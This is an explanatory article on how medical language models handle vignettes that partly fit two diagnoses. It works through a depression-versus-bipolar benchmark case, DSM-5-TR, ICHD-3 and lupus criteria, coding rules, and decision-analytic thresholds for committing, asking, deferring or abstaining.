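# Ambiguous test cases for medical language models: when two diagnoses each partly fit

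## Cases that partly fit two diagnoses

Medical language models are AI systems that answer health questions in ordinary prose. Researchers test them much as medical schools test students, with short written patient cases called vignettes. Most vignettes have one correct diagnosis. In an ambiguous case, the stated evidence leaves at least two diagnoses open, even to an expert reader. Doctors face the same problem whenever a patient's first account is incomplete. Ambiguous cases show whether a model recognizes that the evidence is not enough to settle the diagnosis, and how it then responds.

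One such case comes from *MENTALBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic psychiatric vignettes. For five months, a patient has had four symptoms that impair daily life: depressed mood, psychomotor change (visible agitation or slowing), feelings of worthlessness or guilt, and thoughts of death. The patient also has manic symptoms, but the outline behind the vignette lists them only as "Presence of Manic Symptoms", without specifying their type, number or timing. The model chooses from persistent depressive disorder, major depressive disorder, bipolar I disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. According to the benchmark, the correct answer is both major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder.

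Confusing major depression with bipolar disorder can hurt the patient. Doctors typically treat major depression with antidepressants, while bipolar disorder requires long-term mood stabilisers. Niktabe and Massoubre (2026) report in *Distinguishing bipolar disorder from unipolar depression in general practice*, a review of 36 studies, that antidepressants can trigger mania or rapidly alternating episodes in patients with unrecognised bipolar disorder. They add that the correct diagnosis of bipolar disorder often comes more than ten years late.

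### Criteria sets, and how a patient can partly meet one

Psychiatric manuals define a disorder by a criteria set, which lists the symptoms, counts, durations and exclusions required for the diagnosis. The standard American manual is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), whose current edition is DSM-5-TR. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) lists its rules for depression. For a major depressive episode, the patient must have at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, as a change from how the person functioned before, and one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must cause distress or impairment, and no drug or other medical condition may account for them. A diagnosis of major depressive disorder also requires that no psychotic disorder explains the episode better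 and that the patient has never had a manic or hypomanic episode.

As summarised in *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* (Muhammad, 2026), the rules for a manic episode have the same structure. The table compares the case with both sets of rules.

| Requirement | Depressive episode | Evidence in the case | Manic episode | Evidence in the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
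| Core feature | Depressed mood or loss of interest | Depressed mood | Elevated, expansive or irritable mood, with increased energy or activity | None given |
| Symptom count | 5 of 9 | 4 | 3 of 7 (4 if the mood is only irritable) | "Manic symptoms", no number |
| Duration | 2 weeks | 5 months | 1 week, or any length if the patient is in hospital | None given |
| Severity | Distress or impairment | Impairment | Serious impairment, need for hospital care, or psychosis | None given |
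| Exclusions | Drugs, other medical conditions | None given | Drugs, other medical conditions | None given |

The patient is one symptom short of the five needed for a depressive diagnosis. The outline deliberately omits information about sleep, appetite, energy, concentration and interest. *MENTALBENCH* also sets the threshold at five, but it lists fewer symptoms in cases like this one to imitate patients who describe only their main complaints. One more question might therefore reveal a fifth symptom. If the patient has only four, the manuals have separate rules for that.

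It is not even known how far the manic symptoms fall short of a diagnosis. Three days of racing thoughts and little sleep fall below every threshold. Four days can amount to hypomania, a shorter and milder state than mania that does not markedly impair functioning. In someone who has had a full depressive episode, hypomania points to bipolar II disorder instead. A week of the same symptoms with serious impairment can be mania. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, requires only "several" manic symptoms, and *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* criticizes it for setting no minimum number.

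The most important missing fact is the one that would rule out one of the competing diagnoses. Here, it is whether the patient has ever had a manic episode. Major depressive disorder excludes anyone who has had one. Bipolar I disorder requires at least one manic episode but no depressive episode, according to *DSM-5 Changes* (2016), from the US mental health agency SAMHSA. If the history includes a full manic episode, the choice between the two diagnoses no longer depends on the missing fifth depressive symptom. If the history rules out mania and hypomania, it rules out bipolar I disorder, but the patient still has one too few recorded symptoms for major depressive disorder.

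The manic symptoms do not by themselves establish bipolar disorder, because DSM-5 allows a depressive episode "with mixed features", meaning at least three manic symptoms during a depression, in people who do not have bipolar disorder. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Features in Recurrent Major Depressive Disorder*, found such features in 4.6% of 3,000 Korean women with recurrent depression, after excluding everyone with a history of bipolar disorder. They cite Western figures of 9.6% and 15.5%. Niktabe and Massoubre report that mixed features are about three times as frequent in bipolar disorder, so manic symptoms still make that diagnosis more likely. The psychomotor change does not decide between the two diagnoses, because the outline does not specify whether the patient has slowing, which counts only towards depression, or agitation, which is on both symptom lists.

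### Four situations that look alike

Some cases are hard but still have one correct diagnosis. Suppose the vignette added that six years ago, with no drug or illness to explain it, the patient spent ten days elated and full of energy, slept two hours a night, talked without pause, believed they had a gift for healing and ended up in hospital. A hurried reader might miss the episode because the word "mania" never appears, but it meets the full criteria for mania, so the diagnosis is bipolar I disorder. In this case, a model that declines to name one diagnosis as established has made a mistake.

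The case as it stands is different, because careful reading cannot supply the history and somebody has to obtain it, usually by asking the patient or a relative. Yet a missing fact does not always leave a diagnosis open. If the manic episode of six years ago were on record, for instance, the patient's appetite would still be unknown, but it would not affect the choice between the two diagnoses. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can tell when a judgement is still possible, criticises earlier benchmarks for mostly assuming that a model should abstain when information is missing. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot study of a medical model's confidence, concludes that a refined version of its test should separate "case underdetermined" from "additional information would be useful". A workable check is to imagine each possible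 answer to the open question and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Experts can also disagree even when they have all the facts. The DSM acknowledges that this is likely after a bereavement or financial ruin. Sadness, insomnia and weight loss may be a normal response to the loss, or the patient may have a depressive episode as well. The manual leaves that decision to clinical judgement, based on the patient's history and how their culture expresses grief. Two psychiatrists could read the same complete record and reach different diagnoses, and another interview might not settle the disagreement.

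Finally, a patient may have two conditions. Muhammad reports high rates of anxiety disorders and substance use disorders among people with bipolar disorder. A vignette can therefore contain full evidence for both bipolar I disorder and panic disorder, in which case the correct answer is that both diagnoses are established.

The depression case cannot belong to this last group. A single manic episode rules out major depressive disorder, unless a drug or another medical condition caused the episode, so the patient cannot have both disorders at once. The two-part reference answer must therefore mean "either of these". But *MENTALBENCH* tells the model to determine whether a single diagnosis or multiple diagnoses are correct, which reads more naturally as "both of these", and the paper's error analysis describes answers that leave out a candidate as "missing valid comorbidities". This wording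 makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that applied the exclusion rule strictly might pick only one letter and be marked wrong.

### Five possible responses

A model given one of these cases can commit to one diagnosis or withhold in one of four ways. It can give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, usually ranked. It can also ask for a further finding or test, defer by handing the case to a clinician, or abstain by giving no diagnosis. Replies to the depression case might look like this.

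| Response | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Commit | "The diagnosis is major depressive disorder." |
| List a differential | "Major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder both remain possible, and the findings do not separate them. Bipolar II disorder belongs on the list too, if the manic symptoms turn out to have been mild and brief." |
| Ask | "Has the patient ever had a week or more of unusually high or irritable mood, with far more energy than normal and little need for sleep? What happened at work and at home during that time?" |
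| Defer | "A psychiatrist should take the full mood history before anyone starts an antidepressant, and because of the thoughts of death someone should see the patient today." |
| Abstain | "I don't know." |

A single reply can do several of these things at once, as a good clinician's note often would, but each suits a different situation. In the depression case, the model should ask a question, because the answer could provide the deciding fact. If a test doesn't let the model ask, listing the candidates is the nearest substitute. For the bereaved patient whose record is already complete, more questions may achieve little, so the model does better to set out the two readings or defer. In the hard case with the old manic episode, the model should commit to one diagnosis, and for the patient with bipolar disorder and panic disorder, it should commit to both. Simply abstaining is the least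 useful way to withhold a diagnosis, because it gives the reader neither the remaining candidates nor a next step.

Many evaluations don't distinguish asking for more information from other ways of withholding a diagnosis. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) objects to tests that let a model only decide or abstain, because abstention then covers both a case that one more finding might settle and a case that needs a clinician. Under the criterion for open-ended replies in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a reply passes if it acknowledges that important information is missing, expresses appropriate uncertainty or asks a clarifying question. A model that says mood disorders are difficult to tell apart could therefore earn the same credit as one that asks about past mania, although only the question helps settle the diagnosis.

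### Why exam questions cannot test the choice

Exam writers try to keep ambiguous cases out. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025), a one-page guide for people who write medical exam questions, calls for five answer options, with one correct and the others "plausible but clearly incorrect", and lists multiple correct answers as a pitfall. The depression case is a defective question by that standard, which is sensible for an exam because a student who loses a mark deserves a clear reason. The National Board of Medical Examiners, which produces the US licensing exams, also warned in its *item writing guidelines* (2003) that when a question lets examinees select every true option, they must guess how true an option has to be for the writer to count it as true, and that this guess may have little to do with clinical skill.

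Those rules carried over into the tests for language models. Early medical benchmarks such as MedQA use multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that such benchmarks often capture a single moment, while clinical work involves repeated steps, and that evaluators increasingly consider them insufficient for judging whether a model is ready for clinical use.

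If the depression case were an exam question with major depressive disorder as the only correct option, a model that considered the two diagnoses equally likely and picked one at random would earn half a mark on average. A model that asked about past mania would earn nothing, because asking a question isn't one of the options. Guessing never scores lower than withholding an answer, and the score doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge. A single-best-answer question also requires only the option that fits best, and a diagnosis can fit better than its rivals without being established. *MENTALBENCH* includes a single-answer question with the same four depressive symptoms but without the manic ones. The correct answer is major depressive disorder, even though the patient is still one symptom short of that diagnosis.

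High exam scores are weak evidence of how a model handles an open case, where a patient describes symptoms such as low mood and restless nights and there are no answer options. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models, and the strongest beat the human-expert baseline on MedQA's licensing-exam questions. The same models did much worse on the same questions without the answer options. The paper's most direct interpretation is that a substantial part of the multiple-choice score reflects skill in using the options, either by ruling out the implausible ones or by recognising the right one.

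*MENTALBENCH* lets a model pick more than one answer for the depression case. The model can therefore keep two diagnoses open, but it still cannot ask a question or defer the diagnosis.

The letter a model chooses also doesn't show how confident it was. Two models can both choose depression, one with 51% confidence and the other with 99%. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. Measuring this requires many cases and a stated probability for each, because a single answer is either right or wrong. *MENTALBENCH* describes its models as struggling to "calibrate their confidence", but its scores are based on the letters they chose, not on stated probabilities. The scores are evidence about when models commit to a diagnosis, but calibration in the statistical sense needs a separate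 test.

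## How diagnostic manuals handle partly met criteria

A doctor has to write something in the record even when a patient only partly fits a diagnosis, so diagnostic manuals have rules for that situation, which differ by field. A psychiatrist can record that the diagnosis is still open, while a headache specialist often has to apply a ranking and name one diagnosis. In lupus research, a patient who scores two points below the threshold is left out of the study, even if their own doctor thinks they have lupus.

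### Psychiatric labels for an open diagnosis

The simplest way to handle partly met criteria in DSM-5-TR, which the American Psychiatric Association published in 2022, is to add the word "provisional" in brackets after the diagnosis. According to Knowt's *DSM 5 TR Notes Elements of a Diagnosis*, a set of student notes on the manual, clinicians can do this when they don't yet have enough information to determine that the patient meets the criteria but have good reason to expect that they will get it. A typical example is a patient who seems to have major depression but can't give an adequate history, when a relative or old records should be able to supply it. The 2013 edition instead required a strong presumption that the patient would turn out to meet the full criteria.

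Some patients have symptoms that cause real distress or impairment but don't meet the full criteria for any disorder. For them, the American Psychiatric Association's manual includes an "other specified" and an "unspecified" category in each group of disorders. Clinicians use "other specified" if they record why the patient doesn't meet the criteria, and "unspecified" if they don't. The Association leaves that choice to clinical judgement and gives the emergency room as an example of a place where a clinician may not know enough to be specific.

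The 2013 edition of the DSM had one unspecified category for depressive disorders and another for bipolar disorders, so a clinician who couldn't tell which group a patient belonged to still had to choose one. The 2022 revision added "unspecified mood disorder" so that clinicians no longer had to make that choice. According to Consultant360's *DSM-5-TR Updates Persistent Depressive Disorder Diagnostic Criteria, Suicidal Behavior Codes*, the category is for irritable or agitated patients when too little is known to make a specific diagnosis, because irritability can indicate either depression or bipolar disorder.

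The table applies these labels to the patient with four depressive symptoms and undescribed manic symptoms.

| Label | What it requires | Fit with the case |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder (provisional) | The missing history should become available | Possible if a relative or old records can supply it, but the label already favours depression |
| Bipolar I disorder (provisional) | The same | The same, except that the label favours bipolar disorder |
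| Other specified depressive disorder, "depressive episode with insufficient symptoms" | Depressed mood and at least one other symptom for two weeks, with distress or impairment, in someone who has never met the criteria for another depressive or bipolar disorder | Four symptoms are enough, but a past manic episode would rule it out |
| Unspecified depressive disorder, or unspecified bipolar disorder | The clinician can tell which group the illness belongs to | The evidence doesn't show which |
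| Unspecified mood disorder | Mood symptoms that fall short of every full criteria set, with no good way to choose between the two groups | Fits the case as it stands |

The best label today is therefore unspecified mood disorder, which is neither major depression nor bipolar disorder. *MENTALBENCH* did not include it among its four options. The label reflects the evidence available so far, and the clinician should replace it once the history is known.

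Even with more information, the new diagnosis may be neither of the original two. Suppose the patient's sister confirms that the patient has never had a manic or hypomanic episode, and a full interview reveals no fifth depressive symptom. The diagnosis is then other specified depressive disorder, although many doctors would probably treat it much like major depression.

### Ranking rules for headaches

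Headache specialists use the third edition of the International Classification of Headache Disorders (ICHD-3). The fourth edition will probably be ready by 2030, according to the International Headache Society's *Classification Committee minutes Sep25* (2026). According to ICHD-3, the most frequent difficulty in diagnosing headaches not caused by another disorder is telling tension-type headache from mild migraine.

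A patient who meets all but one of the criteria for migraine has "probable migraine", and "probable tension-type headache" is a matching category. In both names, "probable" means that exactly one criterion is missing and does not refer to a percentage.

A hypothetical patient has had three headaches a month for six months, each lasting about eight hours. The pain is moderate and pressing, on one side of the head, and walking doesn't make it worse. Light bothers the patient during an attack but noise doesn't, and there is no nausea. The table compares these attacks with the ICHD-3 criteria for migraine without aura and for *2.2 Frequent episodic tension-type headache*.

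| Criterion | Migraine without aura | Met? | Frequent episodic tension-type headache | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Number | At least 5 attacks | Yes | At least 10 episodes, on 1 to 14 days a month, for more than 3 months | Yes |
| B. Duration | 4 to 72 hours | Yes | 30 minutes to 7 days | Yes |
| C. Pain (2 of 4) | One-sided; pulsating; moderate or severe; worse with activity | Yes: one-sided, moderate | On both sides; pressing; mild or moderate; not worse with activity | Yes: pressing, moderate, not worse with activity |
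| D. Other symptoms | Nausea or vomiting, or sensitivity to both light and noise | No | No nausea or vomiting, and sensitivity to no more than one of light and noise | Yes |
| E. Alternatives | No other headache diagnosis explains it better | Yes | No other headache diagnosis explains it better | Yes |

The attacks meet every criterion for tension-type headache and all but one for migraine, which makes migraine only a probable diagnosis. (Strictly, migraine criterion A counts only attacks that meet B to D, so a patient whose attacks all fail D also fails A. The "all but one" rule makes sense only if A counts every attack.) Under the general rules in ICHD-3's *How to use the classification*, a definite diagnosis always outranks a probable one, so the doctor records frequent episodic tension-type headache.

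Suppose the same patient had come in after two months, with six attacks. That is enough to meet criterion A for migraine but not for tension-type headache, so each diagnosis is one criterion short and both are only probable. Under a second rule, in ICHD-3's *2.4 Probable tension-type headache*, migraine ranks before tension-type headache, so the doctor records probable migraine. In the fourth month, with the tenth attack, the diagnosis changes to tension-type headache, although the pain has not changed.

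The two versions of criterion D are opposites, so no attack can fully meet both sets of criteria. The diagnosis for this patient therefore depends on noise. If both light and noise bothered the patient, the attacks would meet every criterion for migraine, and tension-type headache would be only probable. The ranking rules work when a patient has said that noise is not a problem. They don't help when nobody has asked, because the patient may have a symptom that the record doesn't mention. A vignette that mentions light but not noise is ambiguous, and a model that immediately applies the rule that a definite diagnosis outranks a probable one has misread it.

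For other pairs of headache types, one attack can meet both sets of criteria. The doctor then has to use all other available information to decide, such as how the headaches began, the family history and the effect of drugs. A patient may also have some attacks that meet one set and some that meet the other. Both diagnoses are then correct, and ICHD-3 recommends a headache diary to tell the attacks apart.

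The answer can also depend on the purpose of the diagnosis. If the patient already has a migraine diagnosis and is in a drug trial that counts migraine attacks, an attack like the one in the table counts as migraine under ICHD-3. This is because mild attacks, or attacks treated early, often lack one of the usual features but still respond to migraine drugs.

Specialists have considered stricter criteria for tension-type headache, to exclude migraines that resemble it. ICHD-3 puts the stricter criteria in an appendix for research, because they would leave more patients with only a "probable" diagnosis and there is no evidence that the change would help those patients.

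### Points for lupus, and why they don't make a diagnosis

Systemic lupus erythematosus, or lupus, is an autoimmune disease that can affect the skin, joints, blood, kidneys and brain. Its best-known criteria use a points system. Aringer, Costenbader and colleagues developed them with support from the European and American rheumatology societies and published them in *2019 EULAR/ACR Classification Criteria for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2019).

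A patient counts as having lupus if they have ever tested positive for antinuclear antibodies, as nearly everyone with lupus does, and score at least 10 points. Findings in ten areas are worth 2 to 10 points each. Only the highest-scoring finding in each area counts, and only if no other condition explains it better.

A patient might have a positive antibody test and a kidney biopsy showing class V lupus nephritis, one of several patterns of kidney inflammation in lupus. The biopsy counts for 8 points, which is below the threshold if there are no other findings. An unexplained fever adds 2 points, enough to reach the threshold. The fever doesn't make the kidney disease worse, and the disease needs treatment either way.

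The threshold was a compromise between finding people with lupus and excluding those without it. A panel of experts, working from case vignettes, first agreed on a score above 83 out of a possible 305. Aringer and colleagues tried that cut-off on 501 people with lupus and 500 with similar conditions. It excluded 98.8% of the people without lupus but found only 81.6% of those who had it. A cut-off of 70 excluded 95.2% and found 95.4%. The researchers chose the lower cut-off, adjusted some of the weights and rescaled the points so that the threshold became 10.

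In a separate group of 1,270 people, the final criteria correctly identified 96.1% of those with lupus and excluded 93.4% of those without it, leaving about 27 missed patients and 38 false positives. But the researchers had already dropped 68 of the 2,339 people originally submitted because the experts who checked their diagnoses could not agree. The accuracy figures therefore provide little evidence of how well the criteria work in ambiguous cases.

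These are classification criteria, which researchers use to put similar patients into a study, rather than diagnostic criteria, which help a doctor decide what is wrong with one patient. A trial can turn away someone who probably has lupus because their score is low. Aringer and colleagues warn against refusing to treat that person for the same reason, and leave the diagnosis to a trained physician.

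*The Multiple Faces of Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a 2024 review, notes that nobody has developed diagnostic criteria for the disease. Doctors often use the classification criteria as an aid instead, but these misclassify some patients. *Challenges in the diagnosis of systemic lupus erythematosus*, a 2025 review, lists lupus hepatitis and inflammation of the heart muscle among the features of lupus that the criteria leave out.

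Two sets of criteria for the same disease can also select different people. The SMILE trial, reported in *A Randomized, Placebo‐Controlled Trial of Hydroxychloroquine in Incomplete Lupus*, enrolled people who had some features of lupus but did not meet the 2012 criteria. When the investigators rescored the participants under the 2019 criteria, 18 had enough points at the start of the trial. Eleven of those 18 never met the 2012 criteria during the trial. Of the 24 participants who later met the 2012 criteria, only three had met the 2019 criteria at the start. The investigators had no data on fever, so the 2019 count may be slightly low.

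Rheumatologists have names for conditions that don't fit a single diagnosis. A patient with undifferentiated connective tissue disease has signs of an autoimmune connective tissue disease, usually with antinuclear antibodies, but doesn't meet the criteria for any particular one. Some of these patients develop lupus or a related disease years later, and others never do. Asking more questions may not settle the diagnosis, because the distinguishing features may not have developed yet. A patient with overlap disease has enough evidence for two of these diseases at once, such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis.

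### "Probable" in a clinic and in a hospital

After a doctor writes a diagnosis, a medical coder turns it into a standard code for billing and statistics. US coders follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), issued by two federal health agencies, CMS and NCHS, and in force from October 2026 to September 2027. If the clinician states that the patient has major depressive disorder, the coder can assign the code without counting symptoms, whatever criteria the clinician used.

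The coding rules for uncertain diagnoses depend on where the doctor saw the patient. If a psychiatrist in an outpatient clinic writes "probable bipolar I disorder", the coder must not code bipolar disorder. The same applies to diagnoses marked with terms such as "suspected" or "working diagnosis". The coder instead records whatever is certain, such as the patient's symptoms.

If a psychiatric hospital discharges the same patient with the same words in the final diagnosis, the coder records bipolar I disorder as if the doctors had confirmed it. The reasoning is that the tests, observation and first treatment in hospital closely resemble those for a confirmed case. CMS and NCHS make exceptions for HIV, Zika and COVID-19, which coders may record only when confirmed.

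In hospital records, a discharge code for bipolar disorder can mean that the doctors were sure, or that they still had doubts when the patient went home. If a benchmark uses the code as its reference answer, a model that answers "probably bipolar disorder, but not established" may lose marks even when the doctors reached the same conclusion.

The term "other specified" has different meanings in psychiatry and in the coding rules, so a model could use it correctly under one system and be wrong under the other. In psychiatry, it means that the clinician has recorded why the patient falls short of a full diagnosis. In the coding rules, it means that the record contains a detail that has no specific code.

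### Naming the rule book in the question

The same facts can therefore have several correct answers, depending on the question. For the depression case, a test could ask any of these:

- "Under DSM-5-TR, and using only this information, what diagnosis would you record after today's clinic visit?" The answer is unspecified mood disorder.
- "Which diagnoses are still possible?" The answer is a list that includes major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder.
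- "Does this patient qualify for a trial that requires a DSM-5-TR diagnosis of major depressive disorder?" The answer is no, at least not on this evidence.

If the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", a model can give one of these answers and lose marks because the test writer had another in mind. Test writers should name the manual and edition in the question, state whether the answer is for treatment, research or billing, and give the setting for coding questions. The edition matters because the 2013 DSM has no category for unspecified mood disorder. Any answer options need to include the manual's category for an open diagnosis.

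Naming the manual makes a test case less realistic, because real patients don't come with a specified set of diagnostic rules. It might also let a model score well by reciting the rules without looking closely at the evidence. Two versions of the headache case can help check for this. In one, the patient says that noise is no problem, and in the other, the vignette doesn't mention noise. Under ICHD-3, the first patient has tension-type headache. For the second, the model should ask about noise before it applies the ranking.

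## When leaving a diagnosis open is the better decision

Asking a headache patient about noise takes a few seconds and can change the diagnosis, so a model should ask. Other choices are harder because leaving a diagnosis open also has drawbacks. Treatment may start later, a specialist has to spend time on the case, and the next test may be expensive or unpleasant. Decision analysis is a way to weigh these drawbacks against the harm of a wrong diagnosis. For each response, the analyst scores how bad every possible outcome would be, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The best response has the lowest total.

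### Chow's rule for committing or deferring

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when an automatic classifier should reject a case rather than classify it. The same reasoning applies to a medical model that can either name a diagnosis or defer to a clinician. Suppose a wrong diagnosis causes a loss W, deferring causes a loss D, and the model's preferred diagnosis has a probability e of being wrong. Naming that diagnosis then causes an average loss of e × W, so the model should name it only if e × W < D, or equivalently e < D/W.

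The rule works for any number of diagnoses. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection. The classifier rejects a case if the most likely category has a probability of 1 − c or less.

Suppose that 60% of patients with four depressive symptoms and undescribed manic symptoms turn out to have major depressive disorder, and 40% bipolar I disorder. Suppose also that the penalty is 10 points for a wrong label and 2 points for deferring to a psychiatrist. These numbers are illustrative and ignore other possibilities, such as bipolar II disorder. A model that names depression is wrong 40% of the time, so its average penalty is 4 points. The average penalty for naming bipolar disorder is 6 points, so deferring, at 2 points, is the best choice. Chow's rule leads to the same choice, because it favors deferring when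 the chance of error is above 2/10, or 20%, and here even the more likely diagnosis has a 40% chance of being wrong.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same 20% threshold as an example, so the classifier commits only when its confidence is above 80%. How far above doesn't matter, so it should commit at 88% as well as at 96%.

An error in a probability estimate matters when it moves the estimate across the threshold between deferring and committing. Suppose a model gives this patient an 85% probability of depression when the true probability is 60%. The expected loss from committing then appears to be 1.5, which is lower than the loss from deferring, but the true average loss is still 4.0. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that the true probabilities are usually unknown, and cites work by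 Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed badly when the estimates were far off.

The penalties chosen for deferring and for a wrong label can also determine whether the model should ever defer. With only two candidates, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so if the penalty for deferring is more than half the penalty for a wrong label, the model should always commit. A benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers also sets a ratio between these penalties, even if its designers never discuss it.

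The simple rule also treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose we score the harm of calling bipolar disorder "depression" at 20, because the patient may get an antidepressant that triggers mania, and keep the opposite mistake at 10. The expected harm is then 8.0 for naming depression and 6.0 for naming bipolar disorder, so bipolar disorder is the better label even though it is less likely. Deferring is still better than either, with an expected harm of 2.0.

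### What one more question is worth

The model could also ask whether the patient has ever had a manic episode. Suppose the question costs 0.5 points. Patients forget episodes or remember them as good weeks, so the answer is not always right. Assume that the question is 90% sensitive, meaning that 90% of patients with bipolar I disorder answer yes, and 90% specific, meaning that 90% of patients with major depression answer no. Among 100 patients like this one, the answers would be:

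| Actual diagnosis | Answers yes | Answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar I disorder | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Major depressive disorder | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Of the 42 patients who answer yes, 36 (86%) have bipolar disorder, and of the 58 who answer no, 54 (93%) have depression. Both figures are above 80%, so the model can commit after either answer. It will mislabel 10 of the 100 patients, for an average penalty of 1.0 point per patient. The question adds 0.5, making the total 1.5, compared with 2.0 for deferring and 4.0 for committing immediately.

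In general, if p is the probability of bipolar disorder and the model follows the answer, asking costs:

question + W × [(1 − sensitivity) × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Without the question, the model's best option is to defer, which carries a penalty of 2.0 points. If asking the question added no penalty, the total would fall to 1.0. The question is therefore worth asking if it adds a penalty of less than 1 point.

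That value comes entirely from the chance that the answer will change what the model does. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to affect how doctors manage the patient. A question about appetite would not separate the two diagnoses, so the model would lose half a point and still have to defer. The calculation assumes that the model can identify which question to ask.

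### Thresholds for waiting, testing and treating

Doctors often approach the same problem by considering the probability of a single disease. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer described the therapeutic threshold, the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good when no further test is available. If H is the loss from treating someone without the disease, and B is the loss from failing to treat someone who has it, the threshold is H/(H + B). The threshold is low for a cheap, safe treatment of a dangerous disease and high for a toxic treatment.

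They added testing in 1980, which splits the single threshold in two. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that below the lower "test threshold", the disease is so unlikely that the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the upper threshold, the doctor treats without testing, and between the two, the doctor tests first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how to find the two thresholds. A tested patient can end up correctly treated, needlessly treated, wrongly left untreated or correctly left alone. The doctor weights the value of each outcome by its probability, using the test's sensitivity and specificity, and adds the results. The test threshold is the probability of disease at which this total equals the value of not treating.

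The depression case has thresholds too. Asking and following the answer has an expected loss of 1.5, whatever the probability of bipolar disorder, because the question is equally accurate in both groups. Naming depression without asking has an expected loss of 10 times the probability of bipolar disorder, so it is better than asking only if that probability is below 15%. Naming bipolar disorder without asking is better only above 85%. At 40%, the model should ask. If it can also defer after a surprising answer, asking is the better choice over a wider range, from about 9% to 91%.

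A test is useful when it can move the probability of a diagnosis across a testing or treatment threshold. *Application of GRADE*, a paper on writing guidelines for diagnostic tests, describes asking guideline panel members for their own thresholds to find out how much uncertainty they would accept. Developers of a medical model could ask clinicians the same thing before deciding how much certainty to require from the model.

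*The threshold model revisited* reports that few clinicians use the threshold model at the bedside, and that physicians act at probabilities above or below the thresholds it prescribes, depending on the context. A language model can therefore match what doctors did without having weighed the consequences well.

### When each response is the cheapest

Changing just one number can change the best response. In the "ask first" column, the model receives the answer and then commits or defers, whichever has the lower loss.

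| Change to the example | Commit now | Ask first | Defer now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Ask |
| Old records raise the probability of depression to 95% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | Commit |
| A wrong label costs 1 instead of 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | Commit |
| The patient's memory is poor, so the question is only 70% sensitive and 70% specific | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Defer |
| A wrong label costs 50 instead of 10 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Defer |

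With the forgetful patient, a yes makes bipolar disorder 61% likely and a no makes depression 78% likely. Neither reaches the 80% needed to commit to a diagnosis, so the model has to defer either way and the question doesn't help. Sensitivity and specificity must both reach about 84% before asking has a lower expected penalty than deferring at once. When the penalty for a wrong label is 50, the model may commit only if its chance of error is below 4%, and even a no leaves a 7% chance of error.

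Listing the candidate diagnoses can be the best choice when the reader will take the history anyway. A psychiatrist who is about to interview the patient loses almost nothing if the model writes "major depression or bipolar disorder, past mania unknown". If the penalty for that answer is 0.2 points, it is lower than the penalty for any response in the first row.

Even an "I don't know" with nothing added can be the best answer. Suppose a researcher uses a model to pick patients for a depression study from thousands of old records. Nobody can question the patients, and a psychiatrist's review still carries a penalty of 2 points per record. Leaving out one doubtful record might lose only 0.1 points, so the model should abstain. The penalty for abstaining would be much larger if a patient were waiting for help.

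### Acting before the diagnosis is clear

A model can leave the diagnosis open and still recommend immediate action. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the term "decision threshold" to any medical action, including referring a patient or telling them that they have an untreatable disease. Naming a disease, treating it and sending the patient to hospital can therefore each require a different probability of disease.

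According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. Suppose a patient with a fever has a 10% chance of malaria, and that needless treatment does 2 units of harm while untreated malaria does 100. The expected harm is 1.8 units with treatment and 10 without, so the doctor should treat. The therapeutic threshold, the probability above which treating does less expected harm, is about 2%. But a doctor who recorded malaria as the diagnosis would be wrong nine times out of ten. By contrast, cancer may well be the most likely explanation for a suspicious lung lesion, but doctors want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy.

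In other cases, the competing diagnoses call for the same next step. The depressed patient's thoughts of death need attention today under either diagnosis, while the choice of an antidepressant has to wait for the mood history. A useful reply to the patient would cover both:

"I can't tell yet whether this is major depression or bipolar disorder. Because you have had thoughts of death, please speak to a doctor or a crisis service today. Before you start an antidepressant, tell the doctor about the times when your mood or energy was unusually high."

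If a model's only output is that the evidence is insufficient, it correctly leaves the diagnosis open but fails the patient. Scoring only the diagnostic label would not detect that failure.

### Arguments for committing

Urgent treatment often doesn't need a settled diagnosis, as malaria shows, so leaving the diagnosis open need not delay care. Delay is still the most obvious objection, because withholding treatment does more harm when a patient is severely ill, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes, and a model that keeps asking questions could use up hours the patient needs. But a wrong diagnosis doesn't save time either. A patient with bipolar disorder who gets a confident early diagnosis of depression will not get the right one any sooner.

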